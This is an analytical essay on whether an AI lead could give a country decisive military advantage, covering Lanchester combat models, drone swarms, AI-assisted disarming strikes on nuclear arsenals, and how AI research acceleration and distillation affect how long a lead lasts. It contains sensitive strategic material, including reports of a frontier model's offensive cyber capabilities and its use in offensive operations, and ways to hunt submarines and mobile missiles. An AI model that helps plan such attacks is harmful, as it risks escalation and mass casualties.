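Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revived an objection from the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that its software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. In Vietnam, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

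Advances in AI have weakened some of these objections. Goldfarb and Lindsay were describing the machine learning of 2020, which mostly found patterns in large collections of past examples. Frontier models now write software and draft plans for unfamiliar situations, so a shortage of past battles to learn from matters less than it did. Models that can repair code in minutes also somewhat weaken Parnas's point about programmers, though an hour-long war would still leave little room for mistakes. But better reasoning doesn't enable a model to locate a howitzer that its sensors haven't detected.

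The argument about judgement has a different gap. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a commander who can settle the rules in advance can leave the rest to machines. Settling them is very easy for a government that doesn't much care whom it kills, so the need for judgement may slow down a scrupulous army more than a ruthless one. Even a ruthless army, though, would need rules to avoid bombing its own troops.

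### Mass

The argument from mass is that AI would let an army use cheap drones in huge numbers. By Davis's figures, one Javelin, the standard American anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 small attack drones. If only one drone in ten succeeded, the same money would still buy 13 successful strikes, though the comparison assumes that each does as much damage as a Javelin. An army can't find a skilled pilot for every one of a million drones, but it needs far fewer pilots if the drones can steer themselves.

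Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how a force's strength depends on its size. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the derivation. Suppose red has R units and green has G. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones. Green then loses rR units an hour, and red loses gG. Dividing one loss rate by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, green runs out of units first and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of its units to each shot it receives.

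Under this square law, an army gains less from doubling its accuracy than from doubling its numbers. Suppose AI doubles the chance that a tank hits its target, from 40% to 80%, and changes nothing else. A hundred of these tanks have a strength of 0.8 × 100², or 8,000, which is about the strength of 141 ordinary tanks (0.4 × 141²). So doubling accuracy makes up for being outnumbered by only about 1.4 to 1. Against 200 ordinary tanks, whose strength is 16,000, the side with AI loses all its tanks and the enemy has about 141 left.

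A force needs four times the effectiveness of an enemy with twice its numbers just to draw. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that two sides of exactly equal strength wear each other down to nothing. A force that hits with 40% of its shots can't quadruple its effectiveness through accuracy alone, because it would need a hit rate of 160%. Perfect accuracy would offset an enemy about 1.6 times as numerous, and the rest would have to come from something else, such as firing faster.

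Under Lanchester's linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, so doubling accuracy offsets odds of two to one (0.8 × 100 = 0.4 × 200). *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to hand-to-hand fighting and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. In hand-to-hand fighting, soldiers at the back of a crowd can't reach the enemy. When artillery shells a wood without seeing who is in it, a larger force in the wood gives the shells more to hit, which cancels one of the two benefits of numbers. MacKay adds an exception for a small, technically superior force facing a huge one. The early fighting may follow the linear law even though both sides are aiming, because the small force has targets everywhere and the enemy can't bring all its numbers to bear.

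Better targeting turns blind fire into aimed fire. If both sides get it, more of the fighting follows the square law, under which a smaller advantage in numbers can offset the same lead in accuracy. This weakens the case that AI superiority decides wars, although the leader gains much more if only its own side can aim.

AI might increase an army's numbers as well as its accuracy. If software allowed an army to put three times as many drones in the air, the square law would make it nine times as strong. AI might also help a smaller force fight the enemy one group at a time. If the 200 ordinary tanks arrive in two groups of 100, one after the other, the hundred better tanks fight them to a draw. If they arrive in four groups of 50, the better tanks win and still have about 70 left. Speed and information may therefore be worth more than accuracy, because they help a commander find an isolated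 group and reach it before the others arrive.

These calculations are useful for testing an argument such as "twice as accurate, so twice as strong", but not for forecasting. MacKay reports that Lanchester's equations fit the records of the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes rather badly, and that the best-fitting version differs from battle to battle.

Missiles and drones also behave differently from tank shells, because they arrive in bursts and defenders can shoot them down. Davis prefers a model that Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, designed for missile fights between ships. Suppose ten ships can each stop four missiles, and two hits sink a ship. The fleet can stop a salvo of 40 missiles spread evenly across it, but a salvo of 60 would hit each ship twice and sink them all. In this kind of fight, a modest lead could be decisive, especially for whoever fires first.

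*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds a similar threshold in simulated battles between swarms. When the defenders' weapons fall below a certain range, the attacking swarm fights as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies to one scenario, and the paper notes that the threshold was not obvious in advance. A real navy might not know which side of such a threshold it was on until it was attacked. AI that helps the defenders aim would shift the threshold back in their favor.

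Defenders can respond to large numbers of drones by jamming the radio links to their pilots, but Davis notes that some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead. A drone that picks its own targets needs no link. Defenders can also shoot drones down. The United States has historically paid about twice as much for an interceptor as for an attacking missile. The ratio is far worse against cheap drones, so Ukrainians have begun ramming them with cheap drones of their own. An article quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that autonomous swarms will quickly overwhelm current air defences. It recommends several layers of defence because no single technology will be enough.

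Imitation may be the most serious problem for the side with better AI. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russia built its Lancet attack drones under sanctions using smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computing modules for autonomous targeting. If both sides have self-guiding drones, the square law favours whoever has more of them. Davis notes that Ukraine, the world's 57th-largest economy, can make four million drones a year, and asks what would happen if China decided to mass-produce them. This supports building factories at least as much as it supports having the best AI.

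CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts more weight on the software that selects targets and directs the whole force. That emphasis is reasonable because two swarms of equal size could differ greatly in how many drones reach the fight at the right moment. Petraeus and Flanagan also doubt that the side with the most drones will win. Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* reports that they expect armies that redesign their command around autonomy to win.

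### How armies use their weapons

The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued for two decades that the way armies use their forces, which he calls force employment, explains the results of battles better than technology does. Since about 1917, he writes, firepower has been so lethal that troops in the open die quickly, whatever the latest weapon is. Armies survive by hiding, spreading out and defending in several lines, with reserves further back. An attacker who breaks the first line must then cross more defended ground, further from its own supplies and artillery, while the reserves move in to block it. Skilled attackers can take such ground, but only slowly and with heavy losses.

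Biddle thinks quick victories need what he calls a permissive opponent. France in 1940, Egypt in 1967 and Iraq in 1991 all lost quickly, he argues, because their defences were shallow or exposed, or their troops were poorly motivated. Attacks on deep, prepared defences bogged down at Kursk in 1943, at Basra in 1987 and in southern Lebanon in 2006, even though weapons changed greatly over those years.

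His best comparison is between two Ukrainian attacks on Russian forces in the autumn of 2022. Each army had the same kinds of weapons in both attacks, so the technology was nearly constant. Around Kharkiv, where lower-quality Russian units held a thin line, the Ukrainians retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in less than two weeks. At Kherson, where better Russian units held deep positions, the Ukrainians made little progress for over a month.

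Enthusiasts read the history differently. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* states that whoever innovates and adapts first gains an "often insurmountable edge", and gives the British tank of the First World War as an example. The Allies won, but Biddle describes their 1918 offensives, in which those tanks fought, as slow and grinding, with heavy losses.

AI could still help an army win under Biddle's theory. He says that deep defences and combined arms attacks are very hard to manage, and that skill and motivation are often the best predictor of who wins. An AI that helped an average staff coordinate its artillery, engineers and aircraft as well as an excellent staff would improve the army's skill, but it would do less for troops who didn't want to fight.

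The main challenge to Biddle's argument is that constant sensing may make cover and dispersal ineffective. The defences he describes work because the attacker can't find most of the defenders. If drones and satellites watched every field and AI examined every image, a hidden gun would be nearly as vulnerable as an exposed one, and defending in depth would only give the attacker more targets. In MacKay's terms, tanks at the edge of a wood force the enemy to fire blindly, and they lose that protection once the enemy can aim.

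Davis accepts part of this argument. He thinks bad weather, jamming and decoys will keep the battlefield from becoming fully transparent, but that it has become very hard to gather a large force unseen. Armies need to concentrate to take ground, but concentrating now gets them killed, so they have to scatter, come together briefly to attack, and scatter again.

This would change war greatly but might not help the side with better AI. If both armies can see well, neither can mass for an attack, and a stalemate is likely. Weisiger expects well-supplied defences with advanced AI to become even harder to take. Transparency gives one side a decisive advantage only if that side can see the enemy while its own forces stay hidden. To keep this advantage against a comparable army, it would have to keep its sensors working despite the enemy's efforts to blind them.

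Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay used to see drones as a military revolution but have changed their minds. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they think dominated because states could no longer train good infantry. They argue that drones succeed in Ukraine because Russia can't combine its tanks, infantry and aircraft well enough to drive the drone operators away. But they concede that Western analysts may be judging Russia by an outdated idea of good fighting, and that attrition by drone may be normal in modern war.

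The British scholar Anthony King reaches a similarly cautious view from a study of the American, British and Israeli forces over roughly two decades. He found that they use AI mainly to process intelligence, plan operations and find targets, while human commanders still make the decisions. Because data and enemies keep changing, technology companies send programmers into military headquarters to keep the software running. By King's account, an army gets little from a superior model unless it reorganises its staff and builds a close partnership with the company that makes the model.

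King avoids predicting far ahead, and his evidence comes from the years when armies were just starting to use AI. Petraeus and Flanagan, writing in 2026, already see machines carrying out more missions themselves. If that continues, King's account may describe only an early stage. For now, it fits Biddle's account well, because better planning and targeting improve how an army uses its forces.

### Telling the theories apart

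The clearest test would be an attack on a strong defence with depth, reserves, supplies, good concealment and skilled troops. The attackers would need to be about as numerous and well trained as the defenders, with much better AI as their main advantage. If they broke through within days, with losses they could bear, that would count heavily against Biddle's theory, while a slow advance with heavy losses would count heavily against the belief in AI superiority. If the attack worked once but failed when repeated a few weeks later, after the defenders had changed their decoys and signals, Goldfarb and Lindsay would have been right about how enemies respond.

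No war has yet provided this test. Salinas and LeVay point out that there hasn't even been a battle in which two large forces with drones met before either had dug in. A quick win over a thin or demoralised defence wouldn't distinguish between these theories, because they all predict it.

Loss rates could give an earlier answer. Suppose an army loses 20% of its exposed vehicles in a week but only 2% of its hidden ones. Hiding is then protecting vehicles, whatever the enemy's software can do. If losses among hidden vehicles rose to 15% after the enemy introduced better AI, and stayed there after the defenders had time to adapt, hiding would no longer offer much protection.

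## Theory and tests: could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Even an army that wins every battle can't safely march on a nuclear power's capital, because the losing government can destroy the winner's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size and strength, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear attack. The side with the weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome.

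If AI could take away a rival's power to retaliate, this limit would disappear, and the country with the best AI could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

The idea of a "wonder weapon" comes from a paper that Mitre wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, an American research organisation. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", a term adapted from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. But Mitre defines the cyber version as one that only prevents the enemy from retaliating with a cyber attack. A government that lost all its hacking tools could still retaliate with its missile submarines if it kept them.

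Disarming a nuclear power would take much more. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and again on an 80,000 Hours podcast. They see three ways to do it: destroy all the weapons at once, block the orders to launch them, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches. An attacker could combine the three but would have to act quickly, because many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, firing when their sensors detect incoming missiles and before any have landed.

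*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that a large AI lead could let a country disarm a nuclear power, perhaps by the mid-2030s. Its main claim is that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make it cheap.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean and can stay submerged for months. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. But engineers have made submarines very quiet, and shipping has made the oceans louder. Submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

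AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake that satellite radar may pick up. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for these wakes. Other satellites would fire pulses of light into the water and could detect even a stationary submarine, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

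Sensors may also improve faster than navies expect. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an illustration in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people expecting such rapid progress. One possible route to better sensors is superconductors, which make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but need intense cold, so they are hard to use at sea. AI is beginning to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough.

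The defender only needs to keep the attacker unsure of where its submarines are. A navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay near home, where their navies can protect them with sensor networks and interfere with foreign drones. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent to sensors, countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

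The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well from the 1960s to the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But the Navy never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

### Tracking mobile missiles

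Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding trucks in satellite images than to finding submarines. American analysts probably already have more images and intercepted signals than they can examine, and pictures of the launchers are easy to get because China parades them through Beijing. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes this search as a model project for bringing AI into the American, Chinese and Russian militaries, motivated by the desire to destroy the missiles and to avoid falling behind a rival in using AI.

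Finding a launcher once isn't enough, because it can move while the attacking missile is in flight. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time a launcher truck at 60 kilometres an hour could travel up to 10 kilometres, putting it anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 90 kilometres an hour the area grows to about 707 square kilometres. The attacker would have to watch every truck until the missiles arrived, or blanket large areas with nuclear explosions.

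Winter-Levy's low-tech options for protecting mobile missile launchers include faster trucks, tunnels, netting over roads, and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites and move the launchers through the gaps in coverage.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his term "fog of war machine", which means software that plans deception. An article in War on the Rocks describes one trick such software might use. An army could add the telltale flaws of fake recordings to its genuine radio traffic so that the enemy's software couldn't learn what a real signal looks like.

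Geist also argues that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is reluctant to claim this, which seems wise because proofs about what computers can't do often concern the hardest cases, and a real arsenal might not be one of them.

### Disrupting command systems

A country's forces can't normally retaliate without orders. The American system for giving those orders includes more than 150 parts, among them warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a system, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack the warning systems outright, but might delay or confuse them. Even a short delay would help an attacker whose missiles needed only ten minutes to reach their targets.

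Defenders can make this much harder by cutting their most important computers off from outside networks (air-gapping). Fearon adds that commanders could authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit, so better AI wouldn't help an attacker who already knew their location.

An attacker also couldn't test the malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear war. It would have to practise on a model of a system whose details are secret. It would then have to destroy the victim's weapons before the victim could repair its communications.

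Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### What frontier models can do in cyber operations

Most public evidence comes from commercial software and simulated company networks, which are much easier targets than a nuclear command system. In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In each self-contained puzzle, it had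 to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. The model also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten and completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before. The AI Security Institute reports these results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AI companies have since released stronger models.

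In both network tests, the evaluators gave the model access to the network at the start. The networks had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute says it can't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. An air-gapped nuclear network would be harder still, because gaining access is most of the difficulty.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, was using Mythos Preview by April, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It did so even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a June *Financial Times* report that the agency was using the model for offensive operations with help from about half a dozen Anthropic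 engineers. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) adds that the engineers were helping to build custom applications. The reports rely on unnamed sources and don't reveal any targets or results. They are good evidence that professional hackers find the model useful, but that is a much weaker claim than Ratcliffe's "digital nuclear weapons".

Companies have used the same model to protect themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at 21 organisations and found that reports of serious flaws in their software were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Many of these flaws were found because Anthropic gave software makers early access and up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget, so the increase does not clearly show that Mythos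 is better at finding them. Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos was an advance at exploiting flaws, where it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, bears on whether defenders can ever find all the flaws in their software. Curl's maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools, and Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A government that checked its nuclear software as thoroughly might leave an attacker very little to find. But thousands of people have examined curl's public code, while few outsiders ever see the code that runs a nuclear command system. Some of that code may be old and poorly checked.

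### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few it missed. But long-range missiles from Russia or China travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. A defender might face hundreds of them at once, mixed with decoys. Lalwani thinks American defences could probably stop a single missile but would do far worse against a barrage. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

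AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but Pimpale's better argument is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes broke first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker would go broke first. That example assumes a hundredfold saving, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The forecast depends on how much of the cost of aerospace equipment is office work.

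The figures Pimpale cites, from two American rocket companies, don't quite support that. Research, development and administration made up between 49% and 69% of their spending. If AI did all of it for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the rest, mostly production and parts, to become roughly 70% to 80% cheaper. That could happen, since the price of components also includes engineers' time. For example, a device that helps orient a satellite can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But factories, as well as design offices, would have to change a great deal.

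Even if interceptors were cheap, a nuclear power could deliver a bomb in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles. A desperate government might also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities, and Fearon points out that drug smugglers get through despite great efforts to stop them.

### The arithmetic of near-perfection

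If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear weapons, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each weapon. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by building more weapons: with 200, the original 37% falls to 13%.

Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds. If interceptors stop nine out of ten of the weapons that survive the first strike, only one in 1,000 of the defender's original weapons gets through on average, and the chance that none gets through rises from 37% to about 90%.

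In reality the outcomes wouldn't be independent, which could make complete success much more or much less likely. Suppose all 100 attacks relied on one piece of software that either worked perfectly or failed completely. A 99% chance of destroying each weapon would then mean a 99% chance of destroying them all, but a failure would leave the whole arsenal intact. If the attacker instead had 99 perfect missiles and aimed each at a different weapon chosen at random, the chance of destroying any given weapon would still be 99%, but one weapon would always survive.

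The biggest worry is probably a flaw that affects every attack at once, such as a type of decoy that the AI has never seen. A leader who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a flaw can't put the strike's chance of success above 90%. Improving the odds against each weapon from 99% to 99.99% would raise the overall chance from 33% to 89%, but further improvements could add only about one percentage point.

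An attacker can't remove this doubt with a full rehearsal, because it can't practise on the enemy's actual submarines. Lalwani imagines advisers telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president might trust the advisers completely and still wonder whether the system was right. So a defender's decoys can deter an attack even if they wouldn't have worked, as long as the attacker can't be sure they would fail.

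Some strategists reply that a strike doesn't need to be perfect. American nuclear policy has long included "damage limitation", trying to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible because losing two cities is much better than losing 20. In the example with independent outcomes and no missile defence, the attacker has about a 98% chance of facing three surviving weapons or fewer. Hardly any leader would take that risk to start a war, but one who was convinced that the enemy was about to launch all 100 weapons might.

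### Weighing the two sides

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think second-strike forces will probably survive advances in AI. They say the outcome depends most on whether one country's AI improves faster than its rival can adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors throughout an ocean, and could start building decoys before those systems were ready. It might not notice an AI that suddenly got much better at interpreting data the attacker already had. If AI progress became extremely fast, the attacker could gain this kind of lead within weeks or months. Even then, its armed forces would need time to test the system, write new plans and prepare the thousands of steps in an attack.

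Pimpale recognises that the defender could build more weapons, but thinks a large AI lead would let the attacker counter each one more cheaply. This argument is strongest for expensive weapons such as submarines and silos. It is much less convincing for netting, decoy trucks and speakers that play submarine noises, which a country with mediocre AI can afford in large numbers.

On the evidence so far, AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against Russia, or against China if China keeps improving its forces. A small arsenal with no submarines would be more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would have an 82% chance of destroying all of an arsenal of 20. AI might therefore make a great power bolder towards a minor nuclear state long before it changed the balance between great powers.

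Fearon is confident that AI won't overturn nuclear deterrence unless it can control the minds of enemy leaders. He isn't sure what anyone could do about such an AI, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems if it existed.

### When leaders believe it anyway

A government that fears a disarming strike can protect itself in ways that make accidental war more likely. It can authorise junior officers to launch weapons in case the leadership dies, send missile trucks out on the roads at higher speeds, or rely more on launch on warning, which leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Horowitz (2026) argues that the less confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

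These reactions can occur even if the rival's AI doesn't work. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If they think a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack its data centres or even its nuclear forces while they still can. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a government is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

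Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely, and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis. Suppose one disperses its missile trucks because it has heard that the other's AI can find them. The other sees the trucks moving and suspects an attack is coming. Its generals say their AI has located most of the trucks but will lose track of them within hours. Striking first to limit the damage it would suffer now looks more attractive, although neither side wanted a war and the AI may be wrong about where the trucks are.

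*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to withstand a rival's breakthrough, partly by making the American AI industry harder to cripple. A government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to panic. Lalwani also advises leaders to be careful what they say publicly about being first to a wonder weapon. When Trump promises an AI advantage over every adversary, he may mean to deter them, but a nuclear-armed rival that believes him has a reason to put its missiles on higher alert.

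## Theory: how long would a lead in AI last?

A lead in AI helps a country win a war only if the lead lasts long enough for the country's army to adopt the new system and fight a campaign with it, which could easily take more than a year. Most recent estimates put the United States less than a year ahead of China in AI models. Anyone who expects this lead to be decisive therefore needs a reason to think it will grow.

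### AI that speeds up AI research

The usual reason for expecting a lead in AI to last is that AI may speed up its own development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what this could mean for world power in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thought that the leaders of past technology races had usually been a few months to a few years ahead. If AI took decades to go from human level to far beyond it, several projects would get there at about the same time. If it took only days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had begun.

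Bostrom described the speed of an AI system's improvement as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Human researchers supply the effort at first. Once AI supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so progress accelerates unless the remaining improvements get harder just as fast.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by about 2027, after which companies could run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of AI researchers and make a decade's progress in a year or less. He expected weapons research to speed up next. He estimated that the American-led coalition won the 1991 Gulf War with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar military advantage. But he warned that China could catch up by stealing the models or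 the research behind them, and wanted AI companies to guard both like military secrets.

In 2024 there was little evidence that AI could speed up AI research much, but there is now some. The most detailed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up.

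The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. That is reasonable if the company believes it has a lead, but it means outsiders cannot check the figure.

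OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The finished models aren't necessarily improving seven times faster, because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

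Some observers doubt that AI caused these jumps. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. The company may have fixed the problem in 2026 and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar point about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody credited AI doing the research. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. METR's team partly agrees, since they think other causes probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

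These explanations treat the speed-up as a one-off gain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what would happen if it compounded instead, and finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Both accounts fit what outsiders can see so far, but their predictions will soon differ. The pace of progress would stay steady through 2027 if the gain were one-off, but would keep rising if it compounded.

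### Does faster progress mean a longer lead?

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI then doubles the American laboratory's pace. Six months later, the Chinese laboratory has models as good as the ones that caused the speedup, and its pace doubles too. The American lead in capability has doubled, because six months now brings twice as much progress, but the Chinese laboratory still reaches each level of capability six months after the American one.

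Compounding makes the lead in capability much larger. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the last. The leader completes five doublings in about 31 months. A rival following the same path six months behind has completed only three, so the lead has grown from half a doubling to two. If nothing interferes, the rival will reach the leader's current capability six months later. Believers in a decisive advantage expect the leader to interfere, or to have weapons so superior by then that a six-month lead is decisive.

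The gap in time grows only if the rival doesn't get the same speed-up. The most likely reason it wouldn't is a shortage of computing power, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the American laboratory in the example doubled its pace and the Chinese one never did, the American lead after a year would equal 18 months of progress at the old pace.

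### Copying the leader

A follower can often avoid repeating the leader's research. One method is distillation, in which the follower asks the leader's model a large number of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The follower doesn't need to see how the leader's model works inside.

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes how Stanford researchers in 2023 spent about $600 using distillation to make a model that followed instructions well. Distillation saved them only the last stage of the work, because they started from a model that Meta had already trained. Elbaum puts the cost of that training at $82,000.

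Chinese developers now use distillation widely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 documents, describes a typical project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that some analysts saw other explanations, while federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

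Recent delays suggest that distillation matters a good deal, though they don't show that it explains everything. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Business Times, the Chinese company Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, which a new US rule restricts.

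Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a rival. It doesn't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It also requires being able to query the teacher, so a company could prevent rivals from distilling its best model by using it only for its own research, although it would give up sales of that model.

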